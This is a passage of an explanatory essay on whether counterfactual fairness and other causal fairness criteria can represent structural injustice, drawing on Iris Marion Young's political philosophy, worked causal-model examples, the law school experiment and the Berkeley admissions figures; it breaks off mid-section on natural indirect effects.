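# Can counterfactual fairness and other formal methods represent structural injustice?

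## What structural injustice is and what representing it would require

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva introduced in 2017, is a criterion for judging automated decisions about people. Roughly, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, for example if a Black loan applicant had been white. To apply the criterion, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each one is determined. The analyst also has to choose one variable, such as race or sex, as the protected attribute, on which the decision must not wrongly depend. Structural injustice is a term from political philosophy for wrongful disadvantage that rules, material conditions and the actions of many people produce together, often without anyone intending it. Counterfactual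 fairness most easily fits cases where one decision-maker treats one person worse because of a group label. It is much less clear whether this criterion and related causal methods can also represent structural injustice.

The answer matters wherever an institution uses software to help make decisions. A lender scores applicants on income and repayment history, a university ranks them on grades and test results, and a police force sends patrols where it predicts crime from past records. All of these inputs partly reflect where people grew up, which schools they went to and what work was open to their parents. A fairness test that detects only the use of the group label would pass a lender that rejects people because of the effects of segregation, but if the test counted every such effect as bias, the lender might have almost nothing left to predict from.

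Policing illustrates the difficulty. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two imaginary systems. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other waits until someone reports a violent crime, then scans footage from cameras spread evenly over the city. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods because violent crime is more frequent there (five times as frequent in Black neighbourhoods as in white ones, on an estimate they cite), so both expose innocent residents to more stops, searches and shootings. Segregation, disinvestment and redlining (the practice of refusing mortgages in districts that lenders and officials rated as risky, often because of who lived there) contributed to these crime rates. Loi and colleagues argue that the counterfactual criterion condemns both systems equally, since a neighbourhood with a different racial makeup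 would probably have had a different history of investment and a different crime rate. Yet they find the forecasting system more unfair. Their argument rests on that intuition, and it shifts from the race of a person to the racial makeup of a neighbourhood. This shift is hard to avoid, because when the injustice lies in the history of a place, it is not obvious whose attribute the analyst should imagine changing.

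### Groups as positions

The idea of structural injustice is old, but the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) popularised the term in the 2000s, according to the review article *Structural injustice*. Her theory of structure begins earlier. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, Young answered critics who dismissed feminist, anti-racist and gay-rights movements as "identity politics". She argued that these critics assumed that members of a group share some essential attributes. That view fails for familiar reasons. Whatever the attribute, some people whom everyone counts as members lack it. Members also disagree about their interests and about whether membership matters to them at all, and each also belongs to other groups.

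Young proposed that a group is defined by its members' relations to one another and to outsiders. Before the British began to conquer the islands now called New Zealand, nobody there thought of a group called Maori. The islanders belonged to dozens or hundreds of groups with different lineages, and they came to seem alike only in comparison with the English. Young contrasts a group with an aggregate, a collection that an outsider assembles by attribute. Her examples include the smokers in an insurer's actuarial tables. A "race" or "sex" column in a lender's data sorts people into aggregates in this sense.

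Groups can differ culturally, in language, customs, worship and food, and structurally, in where they stand in social relations of power, work and resources. The two often overlap, as they do in most racial divisions, but structural difference can also arise without cultural difference. People with disabilities have very different bodies and no single way of life, but they are in a similar position because tools, buildings and expectations presuppose certain abilities. Young thought that gender, race, class, sexuality and ability are best understood as structural, and that most demands of the movements she defended concern jobs, housing, policing and political voice, even where activists put them in cultural terms. Ferguson, in *Justice and the politics of identity*, finds the same shift from identities to positions in Young's wider theory of democracy.

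Young borrows the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage to explain what a structure does to people. Someone who examines the cage one wire at a time cannot see why the bird doesn't fly around the wire. Only the arrangement of many wires, each holding the others rigid, explains why the bird cannot leave. Each difficulty in a person's life can likewise look harmless on its own, as a choice, a preference or bad luck.

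Susan Okin's account of the family, which Young adopts with some additions, describes constraints that together disadvantage women. Good jobs require workers to be free for at least forty hours a week all year round, while society expects families to look after children and other dependants without pay. Women usually take on this care because they grew up expecting to, their own job would pay less than their partner's, or his job leaves him no time. Their employment then becomes more intermittent, less prestigious and worse paid. That makes many of them depend on a man's earnings, which gives him more power in the household and leaves them and their children close to poverty if the couple separates. Schools and employers plan on women doing the caring, so the next couple faces the same choice, even if nobody wants women to be poor.

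In residential segregation, the physical environment also contributes to the injustice. Young describes how discriminatory behaviour and policies confine many people of colour in American cities to certain neighbourhoods, while many white residents who can leave do so. Owners let their buildings decay, and new investors stay away because property seems to be losing value. Economic downturns hit these neighbourhoods harder, and more businesses close. Politicians respond more readily to richer and whiter districts, so schools, fire protection and rubbish collection get worse. Meanwhile, large employers nearby shut and others open in distant suburbs, for reasons that may have nothing to do with race. Children end up with poor schooling and few job prospects, and the dilapidated buildings around them deter further investment. Some of these steps are discriminatory, but others are ordinary responses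 by landlords or employers to the conditions earlier steps created, and the whole outcome can come about without anyone intending it.

Young draws two definitions from cases like these. A structural social group is a collection of people "similarly positioned in interactive and institutional relations" that shape what they can expect from life. Structural inequality exists when the cumulative effects of some people's positions place tighter limits on their freedom and material welfare, compared with people whose positions give them more options. A person's position influences their outcomes but does not determine them. Some people born poor become rich, although Young reads the research as showing that parents' class is still the most consistent predictor of adult income, education and occupation. Structural inequality therefore appears in the distribution of outcomes across many people,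 and one person's success does not refute it.

Neither definition contains a moral verdict, but Young adds one in her later paper *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). She writes that structural injustice exists when people's actions within institutions jointly expose large categories of persons to a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities, while the same processes let others dominate or give them abundant resources. She regards this as a moral wrong distinct from one agent's misdeed and from deliberate repression by a state. Her main case is the clothing industry. J.C. Penney, an American retailer, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and its orders passed through importers, exporters, contractors and subcontractors, most of them under pressure from the firm above. She thinks courts should punish a factory owner who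 breaks labour law, but in most cases nobody can trace which agent's actions caused which part of the result.

### Where other theorists disagree

Many of the philosophers who have taken up this account doubt that structural injustice is nobody's fault. Young's (2011) best-known example is Sandy, a single mother who comes close to homelessness after the owner of her building decides to sell, although everyone she deals with behaves decently. In her chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown 2024), Maeve McKeown replies that landlords and governments could prevent cases like Sandy's. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond's work on American housing courts, where 90 per cent of landlords have a lawyer but only 10 per cent of tenants do. A legal-aid programme in the South Bronx between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. McKeown reserves the word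 "pure" for structural injustice that no one could foresee or has the power to remedy. She calls it "avoidable" where powerful agents could remedy it but fail to, and "deliberate" where they perpetuate it because they profit, as she thinks the big clothing companies do. Jude Browne, the other editor, suggests instead that untraceability may be a defining feature of structural injustice. Desmond's figures are evidence against the idea that everyone in a housing market is equally helpless. They are not evidence against the weaker claim that the harm can arise without anyone aiming at it, which is the claim that matters for modelling.

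In the same collection, Jonathan Wolff separates structural harm from structural injustice. When millions of shoppers start to buy online, existing shops lose trade, but it is at least debatable whether anyone has done the shopkeepers an injustice. To identify structural injustice, Wolff therefore looks for a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to regard that harm as unjust, for instance that it falls on people who were already badly off. Young's definition suggests that somebody else must gain, but Wolff doubts this because, although domination requires a dominator, deprivation may benefit no one.

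Theorists also disagree about what a structure is. Young, following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, held that structures exist only in what people do. McKeown, following Margaret Archer, holds that structures precede what people do and have effects of their own. For example, a landlord has legal power over a tenant before either of them acts. In *What is Structural Injustice?*, a review of the collection, Jugov (2025) is not convinced that Young's view merges structure and action as completely as McKeown claims.

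The claim that structural injustice is a wrong has been the most heavily criticized. Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, asks how something can be wrong without any culprits. On his account, calling a condition a wrong implies that its victims may fittingly resent it. But a natural cause such as a hurricane could in principle have produced the same pattern of social positions, and it is a mistake to resent a hurricane, so the pattern alone cannot warrant resentment. A defender of the idea must then find culprits after all, perhaps among the voters and officials missing from Sandy's story, or explain how resentment can be fitting without them, or concede that the condition is merely bad. Estlund does not choose among these options. Young could reply that a hurricane can create a pattern of positions but only people's continuing conduct can sustain it. Jugov suspects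 that a sexist structure would be unjust even if individual men took care never to exploit it. The question is unsettled among people who agree on nearly all the facts, and Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, complains that McKeown's revision of the theory leaves "injustice" undefined.

### Six requirements for a representation

These disputes leave most of Young's description of structures intact, and we can infer from it what a formal representation would have to contain.

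1. Positions defined by relations. A tenant is the tenant of some landlord, and a high caste has its prestige only because lower castes defer to it. The representation has to include how people stand towards one another. A label on each person separately records at most the outcome of those relations.

2. Constraints that reinforce one another. In Okin's account low pay leads women to do the caring, and the caring lowers their pay. Frye's cage has a quantitative side as well. One wire alone confines nothing, and taking one wire out of a finished cage frees nothing, so an analyst who measures the effect of each wire separately will find every effect close to zero.

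3. Unintended joint effects of many agents. Segregation comes from owners, investors, employers and councils who each act for reasons of their own. Young's *Five Faces of Oppression*, an earlier essay that appeared again in 2014, contains the blunt version: an oppressed group need not have a matching group of oppressors. A model of one lender's decisions has only one agent in it, and every lender in a city might pass a test of its own conduct while their decisions together starve a district of credit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis on the engineering side, arrives at a similar point: unfairness often comes from the pattern of connections in a system, more than from single predictions.

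4. A shared material environment. Young follows Jean-Paul Sartre in counting the physical residue of past action as part of the structure: buildings, transport, even rivers in their relation to what people do. A closed factory is a condition of a place. Everyone who lives nearby faces it, and it is a trait of none of them.

5. Persistence over time. Archer's theory gives a usable order of events. People inherit a structure, act within it, and leave behind a somewhat different structure for others to inherit. Data from a single year can reveal a gap between groups, but cannot distinguish a gap that is closing from one that renews itself.

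6. A verdict that the result is wrong. The shopkeeper who loses trade and the tenant who loses her home might have causal diagrams of the same shape. A representation of injustice has to mark the difference between them and give a reason for it.

### Three senses of "represent"

People who argue about whether a model can represent structural injustice often mean different things by "represent". They may mean describing a structure with variables and equations. For example, a model could state that disinvestment in a district lowers the value of its homes, and that lower values make it harder for the owners to borrow. They may also mean learning from data whether those relations hold and how strong they are, or judging the structure unjust.

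Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A modeller can write down a vicious circle that nobody has measured. A large data set can contain a strong pattern that several different structures would explain equally well. Two people can accept the same well-supported model and still disagree about whether the result is an injustice or a misfortune. The first five requirements concern stating and learning, and the sixth concerns judging. Young also held that people in different positions know different things about how their society works, so it may matter who does the stating.

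The simplest measures of fairness compare rates between groups without a causal model, and do not represent structural injustice. Let A be the protected attribute, Y the true outcome (1 if an applicant would repay) and Ŷ the decision (1 if the lender approves). Demographic parity requires that each group receive a given decision at the same rate, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). Equality of opportunity concerns whether qualified individuals are "similarly likely to receive positive decisions" (*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, 2026); in symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in the first group and 25 in the second would repay. A lender that approves 40 of the 50 and 20 of the 25, and nobody else, satisfies equality of opportunity because it approves 80 per cent of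 the good borrowers in each group. It violates demographic parity because its overall approval rates are 40 and 20 per cent. To equalise those rates, it would have to refuse more good borrowers in the first group or lend to people in the second who would default.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates complaints that a person fared worse than others from complaints that she fared worse than she should have. Both measures capture only the first kind, so a lender that refused everybody would meet demographic parity. A more important limit for structural injustice is that the figures in the example stay the same whether the gap between 50 and 25 came from chance, from the applicants' own choices or from forty years of disinvestment in the districts where one group lives. An analyst needs a model of causes to tell these histories apart.

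## How counterfactual fairness works

### Causal models and the three steps

Counterfactual fairness relies on causal models developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines such a model as three sets, (U, V, F). V contains the observed variables, such as an applicant's race, test score and grades. U contains the background factors, which are unobserved inputs that no variable in V causes. F contains an equation for each variable in V, which determines its value from its direct causes and some of the background factors. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows must not form a loop, so an analyst can represent Okin's circle of low pay and unpaid care only by using separate variables for each year.

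Statisticians call these equations "structural equations", and the full name of the model is "structural causal model". Here, "structural" means that an equation describes how a variable, such as the yield of a wheat field, comes about. This meaning is unrelated to structural injustice.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. The analyst deletes the variable's equation, puts a constant in its place and leaves all the other equations alone. This imitates an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide which patients get a drug. A counterfactual goes further, because it concerns a particular person about whom we already know something. To work out what would have happened to her, the analyst takes three steps:

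1. Abduction: infer her background factors from what we have observed about her. Often several values are possible, and the result is a probability distribution.
2. Action: intervene on the protected attribute, setting it to the other group.
3. Prediction: recalculate every variable that the change affects, using the remaining equations and her own background factors.

Suppose a student's test score X equals her ability U, minus 2 points if she belongs to a disadvantaged group. With A = 1 for members and A = 0 for everyone else, X = U − 2A. A college wants to predict a later grade, which is half the score. One member of the group scores 6. Abduction infers that her ability is 8, action sets A to 0, and prediction gives a counterfactual score of 8. If the college predicts half the score, it predicts a grade of 3 in the actual world and 4 in the counterfactual one, so the prediction depends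 on her group. If it predicts half her ability, it predicts 4 in both, so the prediction is fair. But her actual grade will be 3, so the fair prediction is one point too high.

The model now represents all of the group's disadvantage as a single number, 2. The arithmetic would be the same whether that number stood for underfunded schools, a hostile examiner, evenings spent looking after younger siblings, or all of these together. Every member of the group loses the same 2 points. The action step gives them back to only one student and changes nothing for anyone else in her school.

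### The formal definition

Let Ŷ be the prediction, A the protected attribute and X the other observed variables. Write Ŷ_{A←a}(U) for the prediction a person would receive if an intervention set A to a while her background factors stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x and a that we might observe, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

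Both sides of the equation start from the same facts about the same person. The left side gives the probability of each prediction for her as she is, and the right side gives that probability if her protected attribute had been different. The definition uses probabilities because her data rarely determine her background factors exactly.

People easily confuse this comparison with two others. The first is between different people with the same observed data. A non-member who also scores 6 has an ability of 6, so the ability rule predicts 3 for him and 4 for her. Counterfactual fairness allows this difference because each would have received the same prediction in the other group. The second is between averages. An analyst could require the overall approval rate to be the same whether everyone's attribute were set to a or to a′. Kusner and colleagues reject that requirement as too weak, because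 a rule could satisfy it while strongly favouring half of the population and strongly harming the other half.

The first of these comparisons led to a dispute about disability. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic imagined a law school applicant whose disability halves the hours she can study, but whose results are still good enough for her to apply. They argued that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this exceptional candidate as an average applicant without the disability. Silva, one of the four inventors of the criterion, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He compares her with an applicant who has the same score and no disability. If a disability never raises anyone's score, she would have scored at least as well as he did if she had no disability, and he would have scored no better than she did if he had one. Any predictor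 that increases with both the score with a disability and the score without one therefore ranks her at least as high as him, though not necessarily higher. How far she rises depends on the size of the disability penalty in the model, which an analyst who has data only on people who managed to apply will probably underestimate.

An easy way to make a predictor counterfactually fair is to use only non-descendants of A, meaning variables that no chain of arrows leads to from A. The 2017 paper states this as a lemma. To prove it, let W be a non-descendant. Both sides of the definition condition on the same x and a, so abduction yields the same distribution of background factors for both. The action step changes only the equation for A. Neither A nor any of its descendants appears in the equation for W, or in the equations of the variables that lead to W. For each value of the background factors,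 W is therefore the same whether we set A to a or to a′. A prediction that depends only on such variables is also the same, and so is its distribution.

The lemma covers causes of the protected attribute as well as variables unrelated to it. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a mother's race, which a predictor could use because it is a cause of her child's race. They suggest that an analyst who finds this odd should add the mother's race to the protected attributes, but Silva has since stressed that the definition does not require this step. This leaves a large loophole for structural injustice. A lender may use the district where someone's grandparents lived, which comes before her own race in any causal graph, unless the analyst protects that variable too.

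A decision rule can also violate counterfactual fairness because of injustice elsewhere, such as in the labour market, even if the decision-maker is not prejudiced. Kusner and colleagues describe a bank that wants to predict who will default. In their model, an applicant gets a job if she is qualified and either the employer is unprejudiced or she does not belong to the group he dislikes. People without jobs default more often. Even if the bank could predict every default, lending on that basis would violate counterfactual fairness, because some of the people it refused would have had jobs if they had belonged to the other group.

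Silva admits that such a loan may not help the applicant, because the customers or employers who held her back are still there and she may end up in debt. Silva therefore argues that institutions should share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks. This proposal does not follow from the causal model.

### Red cars and high-crime regions

The simplest idea for a fair algorithm is to delete the protected attribute from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. The best-known example in the 2017 paper explains why this can backfire. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In a linear version, let A be race, U aggressiveness, X the preference for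 red cars and Y the accident rate, with

X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

An insurer that predicts accidents from X alone charges λX = λ(αA + βU) for some number λ, and this changes with race. If it fits a regression to both X and A, it gets

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU.

The formula now includes race, with a coefficient that exactly cancels race's effect on the choice of car. Its result then depends only on aggressiveness, so the insurer has to use race to make the formula counterfactually fair.

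This trick fails in the high-crime region example, where a city predicts arrests to decide where to send its police. Because of segregated housing, race affects where people live, and people in heavily policed districts get arrested more often whatever they do. Location X now affects arrests Y directly, so Y = γU + θX. A regression on race and location reproduces this relationship, so its predictions keep a term αθA, which depends on race. Kusner and colleagues point out that equality of opportunity does not help either, because the "true outcome" in the data is an arrest, not a crime. They recommend predicting from U instead.

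They define U as all the socioeconomic factors and policing practices that influence both where a person lives and how likely she is to be arrested. No arrow leads from race to U in their graph, so by the lemma a prediction from U is fair. But Young argues in her account of segregation that poverty and patterns of policing make up a large part of race's effect on people. Loi and colleagues assumed that a neighbourhood's investment and crime rate would have differed with its racial makeup, and concluded that crime forecasts violate the criterion. The same definition of fairness therefore gives different verdicts depending on whether the graph has an arrow from race to these social conditions.

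An appendix to the 2017 paper applies the method to 38,609 records of men whom the New York police stopped in 2014. Officers arrested 12.1 per cent of the white men and 19.8 per cent of the Black Hispanic men. The model explains frisks, searches, force and arrests by race and one background factor, "criminality", which is assumed to be independent of race. Kusner, Loftus and their co-authors write that they do not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model. The records leave out everyone the police did not stop, so the analysis misses the effect of race on who is stopped.

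### Learning a fair predictor

The learning algorithm in *Counterfactual Fairness* takes a data set and a finished causal model. For each person, it draws several plausible values of the background factors, given her data, and replaces her record with one copy for each draw. It then fits an ordinary predictor, such as a regression or a neural network, to the enlarged data set, using only the background factors and the non-descendants of A as inputs. For a new applicant, it draws values of the background factors in the same way and averages the resulting predictions.

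In the score example, suppose that half of the students belong to the disadvantaged group and that ability has the same distribution in both groups. The grade is U/2 for non-members and U/2 − 1 for members. The function of ability that minimizes squared error is halfway between these, U/2 − 1/2. The student who scored 6 now gets a prediction of 3.5 in both worlds. Predictions are half a point above the actual grades for members and half a point below for non-members, so both groups lose accuracy equally.

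Analysts can choose among three levels of assumption. At Level 1 they use only observed variables that the protected attribute does not affect, but many problems have few or none. At Level 2 they assume that the observed variables depend partly on unobserved factors and partly on chance. At Level 3 they also assume that each observed variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term, which they can then calculate exactly and use as an input. Each level extracts more information from the data than the one before, but needs stronger assumptions.

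### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues first tested the method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, entrance exam (LSAT) score, undergraduate grade-point average (GPA) and average grade in the first year of law school, which was the outcome to predict. They believed that race and sex influence all the other variables, so Level 1 left them with no variables to predict from.

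For Level 2, they assumed that a background factor called "knowledge", along with race and sex, influences GPA, LSAT and first-year grades. For Level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, and kept the differences between the actual and predicted values. They trained each predictor on 80 per cent of the students and tested it on the rest. The table reports the root mean squared error, which measures how far predictions typically are from the actual grades.

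| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | race, sex, GPA, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | unexplained parts of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Making the predictions counterfactually fair raised the error by 5 to 6 per cent compared with the full model. To check the full and unaware models for unfairness, the team treated the Level 2 model as the truth and simulated students from it, first with their real race and sex and then with altered ones. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a somewhat lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex barely affected the predictions, because the fitted model contained almost no effect of sex on GPA or LSAT.

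The experiment shows that the algorithm works if the model is right, but it did not test the model. The 2017 paper acknowledges that part of any counterfactual model is conjecture, because different sets of equations can fit the same data perfectly, even data from experiments. Later researchers have drawn the law school graph differently. *FairPFN* (2025) adds arrows from GPA to LSAT and from LSAT to first-year grades. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) notes that two parties with different causal models may disagree about the degree to which the same criterion is satisfied.

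The word "knowledge" can also mislead, because the model gives it the same distribution in every racial group. If poor schools left some Black students knowing less law-relevant material, this would appear in the equations as an effect of race on test scores, and "knowledge" would mean what those students would have known with better schooling. A fair predictor would then compensate them, as its designers presumably want. But the model has a single coefficient for the effect of race on the LSAT, which would be the same whether the exam was biased or the teaching was bad. A law school could fix a biased exam by changing it, but fixing bad teaching would require changes in the schools.

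### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity, which requires equal rates across groups. If the two were equivalent, the causal model would add nothing, and counterfactual fairness would ignore the history of a gap between groups just as demographic parity does. Silva wrote a reply disputing their argument.

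Half of the equivalence holds if the background factors have the same distribution in every group, as many models assume. If we average both sides of the definition of counterfactual fairness over all members of group a, the individual data x drop out, and the group's actual predictions have the same distribution as the predictions its members would receive under a′. Because the background factors are distributed alike in both groups, this is also the distribution of predictions that group a′ actually receives, so the rates are equal. In the score example, if ability has the same distribution in both groups, so does half of ability.

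*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this implication for graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Women were admitted at a lower rate overall, largely because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If sex and the other variables have no hidden common cause, a counterfactually fair university must admit men and women at equal overall rates. Berkeley would then fail the test even if every department treated men and women alike, unless the analyst adopts path-specific fairness and declares the choice of department a fair pathway.

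Without the assumption, counterfactual fairness does not imply demographic parity. Suppose a hidden cause affects both ability and group membership, so that average ability is 7 in the disadvantaged group and 8 among everyone else. A predictor that outputs half of each person's ability is still counterfactually fair by the lemma, but its average predictions are 3.5 and 4, which violates demographic parity. An analyst who treats the effects of poverty as a background factor can therefore find that a predictor fully satisfies counterfactual fairness despite a large gap between groups.

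Rosenblatt and Witter also claim the converse, that a predictor with demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial change. They treat the existing prediction as the estimate of the background factor, and the "new" predictor returns that estimate. The estimate is independent of the protected attribute A because of demographic parity, and changing A does not change the new predictor's output because the predictor does not use A.

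Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause. The counterexample in the reply gives each person two scores, one that she would get in group 0 and one that she would get in group 1, and we see only the score for her actual group. In a simple version, the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the predictor returns the score that we see. Both groups then have the same distribution of predictions, so demographic parity holds. Suppose someone in group 0 has a score of 2. Her score in group 1 would come from a normal distribution with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The predictor is counterfactually fair to her if ρ = 1, because she would score 2 again, but not if ρ = 0, because her counterfactual score is then independent of her actual one. No data can tell us which value of ρ is right, not even data from an experiment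 that assigned people to groups at random, because we never see both scores for the same person.

Silva is right on the logic, and the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier result that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their theorem relies on being free to choose the model after seeing the predictor, whereas Silva judges the predictor against a model of how the world really works. Silva grants that the criteria can coincide under strong causal assumptions, for example that the same error term determines a person's score in every group. In practice, though, a company that had equalised its approval rates for other reasons could invent a background factor afterwards and call its system counterfactually fair, and an outsider would need independent knowledge of the causes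 to object.

They also compared six methods on the law school data. One of their simple benchmarks subtracts the group's mean from each ordinary prediction, divides by the group's standard deviation, and converts the result to the mean and spread of the whole population. Two such benchmarks did better than the three methods from 2017 on fairness, accuracy and speed. These benchmarks also kept the order of students within each racial group, while the causal methods changed it. Silva replies that their version of Level 1 was just fairness through unawareness, which is nearly the opposite of the original, and that we should expect methods using different information to rank people differently. In samples of 40 Black students, Silva found that even the ranking by actual first-year grades agreed only weakly with the ranking from an ordinary regression. These data predict law school success poorly,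 so the stability of a ranking is not strong evidence that it is fair.

### When the criteria coincide

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, asked which group fairness measure matches counterfactual fairness in which causal graph, and found three matches.

- Measurement error: race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether anyone commits it. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
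- Selection on the outcome: for example, both a patient's illness and her social position affect whether she has lab tests and so appears in the data. Here the equivalent is equalized odds, which requires equal rates of positive predictions among people with the same true outcome.
- Selection on the predictors: for example, a bank has data only on people whose finances and group membership led them to become its customers. Here it is calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in each group.

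In a test on census income data with an artificial protected attribute, the matching gap between groups was close to zero each time (0.0005, 0.0021 and 0.0040 in absolute value), while the other gaps ranged from about 0.08 to 0.82.

These equivalences depend on three assumptions. The protected attribute must share no hidden causes with the other variables. No effects may cancel exactly, which rules out predictors that rely on cancellation, like the red car regression. And once we know a person's group, knowing the features it affects must not help us predict the outcome any better. The last assumption excludes the most typical cases of structural injustice. For example, if exclusion from good jobs lowers a group's incomes, and low income makes people default, then income helps predict default even among members of the same group, which violates the assumption.

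Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* that counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to demographic parity among people of equal ability. They assume that the analyst can recover ability from the observed data, that ability is independent of the protected attribute, and that chance events, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, are drawn afresh in the counterfactual world. Parity among people of equal ability is stricter than ordinary demographic parity, which only equalises the overall distributions. In one of their simulations, ability raises an observed feature in one group and lowers it in the other. A rule can then satisfy ordinary demographic parity by treating the ablest people in one group like the least able in the other.

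They also returned to the law school data, comparing Black and white students. When they inferred ability with the 2017 model, a method that enforced only ordinary demographic parity cut the gap between students of equal ability to 9 per cent of its original size. When they inferred ability with a neural network, the same method made the gap more than sixteen times larger. Their own method reduced the gap to under 1 per cent of its original size with the 2017 model and to 20 per cent with the neural network. The measured unfairness of a predictor therefore depends heavily on how the analyst estimates unobserved traits such as ability.

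Equal treatment within ability levels still does little to account for differences among members of the same group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that meets demographic parity by admitting only women who faced few barriers. The paper presents counterfactual fairness as the remedy because it applies to individuals, but it can remedy this problem only if the model includes the barriers. The model in the score example deducts 2 points from every member of the group, so it would overcompensate a woman who faced no barriers and undercompensate one who faced many.

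Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested the link between counterfactual and group fairness on photographs. They used image-editing software to change the apparent sex of people in portraits, and human annotators discarded the bad edits. An ordinary classifier trained to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits changed its answer for 10.3 per cent of the edited faces. Training it to treat each original and its edited copy alike reduced this to 2.5 per cent, but the gap in equalized odds between men and women grew from 47 to 51 percentage points.

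They attribute this to hair length, which correlates with sex in these pictures but is not an effect of the facial features that the software edited. A classifier can ignore those features and rely on hair length instead, and the retrained one did so more than before. Altering hair length changed 20 per cent of its answers, up from 15 per cent. When they trained a classifier to rely less on both the edited features and hair length, the gap between the sexes fell to 13 points and accuracy fell by about 2.5 points. Their theorem sets an upper limit on the gap for a counterfactually fair classifier, which depends on how sensitive the classifier is to such correlated traits. In a lender's data, the grandparents' district could have the same effect as hair length, since it correlates with an applicant's race without being caused by it.

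## Deciding which causal pathways are unfair

Counterfactual fairness forbids the protected attribute from affecting a decision through any pathway. Path-specific fairness forbids only effects through unfair pathways, so an analyst who uses it has to decide whether each pathway in the causal graph is fair. Researchers usually illustrate this choice with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the verdict depends on whether the analyst considers a single pathway fair.

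### The Berkeley figures

In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to Berkeley's 101 graduate departments, which admitted 44.2 per cent of the men and 34.6 per cent of the women. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* recounts how the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared men's and women's admission rates within each department and found no significant difference. They concluded that the admissions committees had not discriminated, and attributed the overall gap to societal biases that led women towards departments that were hard to get into.

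*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) lists the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
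| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Just over half of the men, but only 7 per cent of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let A be an applicant's sex, D the department and Y the decision (1 if admitted). Sex may affect admission directly, if a committee treats men and women differently, or indirectly, by influencing which department people apply to. The graph therefore has two pathways, A → Y and A → D → Y. Suppose for now that these variables have no hidden common causes. The total effect of sex is then the difference between men's and women's admission rates, which is about 14 percentage points in the six departments.

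The controlled direct effect fixes the department from outside and changes only the applicant's sex. Writing "do" for an intervention, it is

CDE(d) = P(Y = 1 | do(A = man), do(D = d)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = woman), do(D = d)).

Each department has its own controlled direct effect. In the table, these effects range from 20 points in women's favour in department A to 4 points in men's favour in department E.

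The natural direct effect combines the departments into one number. Pearl imagined that all the women kept their choice of department but changed the sex on their application forms to male. The effect of that change is

NDE = Σ_d [P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = man) − P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = woman)] × P(D = d | A = woman).

If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, about 556 of the 1,835 women would have been admitted. Almost exactly the same number actually were, so the natural direct effect is close to zero. But at the men's rates, departments C and E would have admitted about 34 more women, and the other four about 34 fewer. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* warns that a natural direct effect of zero can hide biases that cancel in this way.

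The natural indirect effect keeps the admission rates for men and changes only the pattern of applications:

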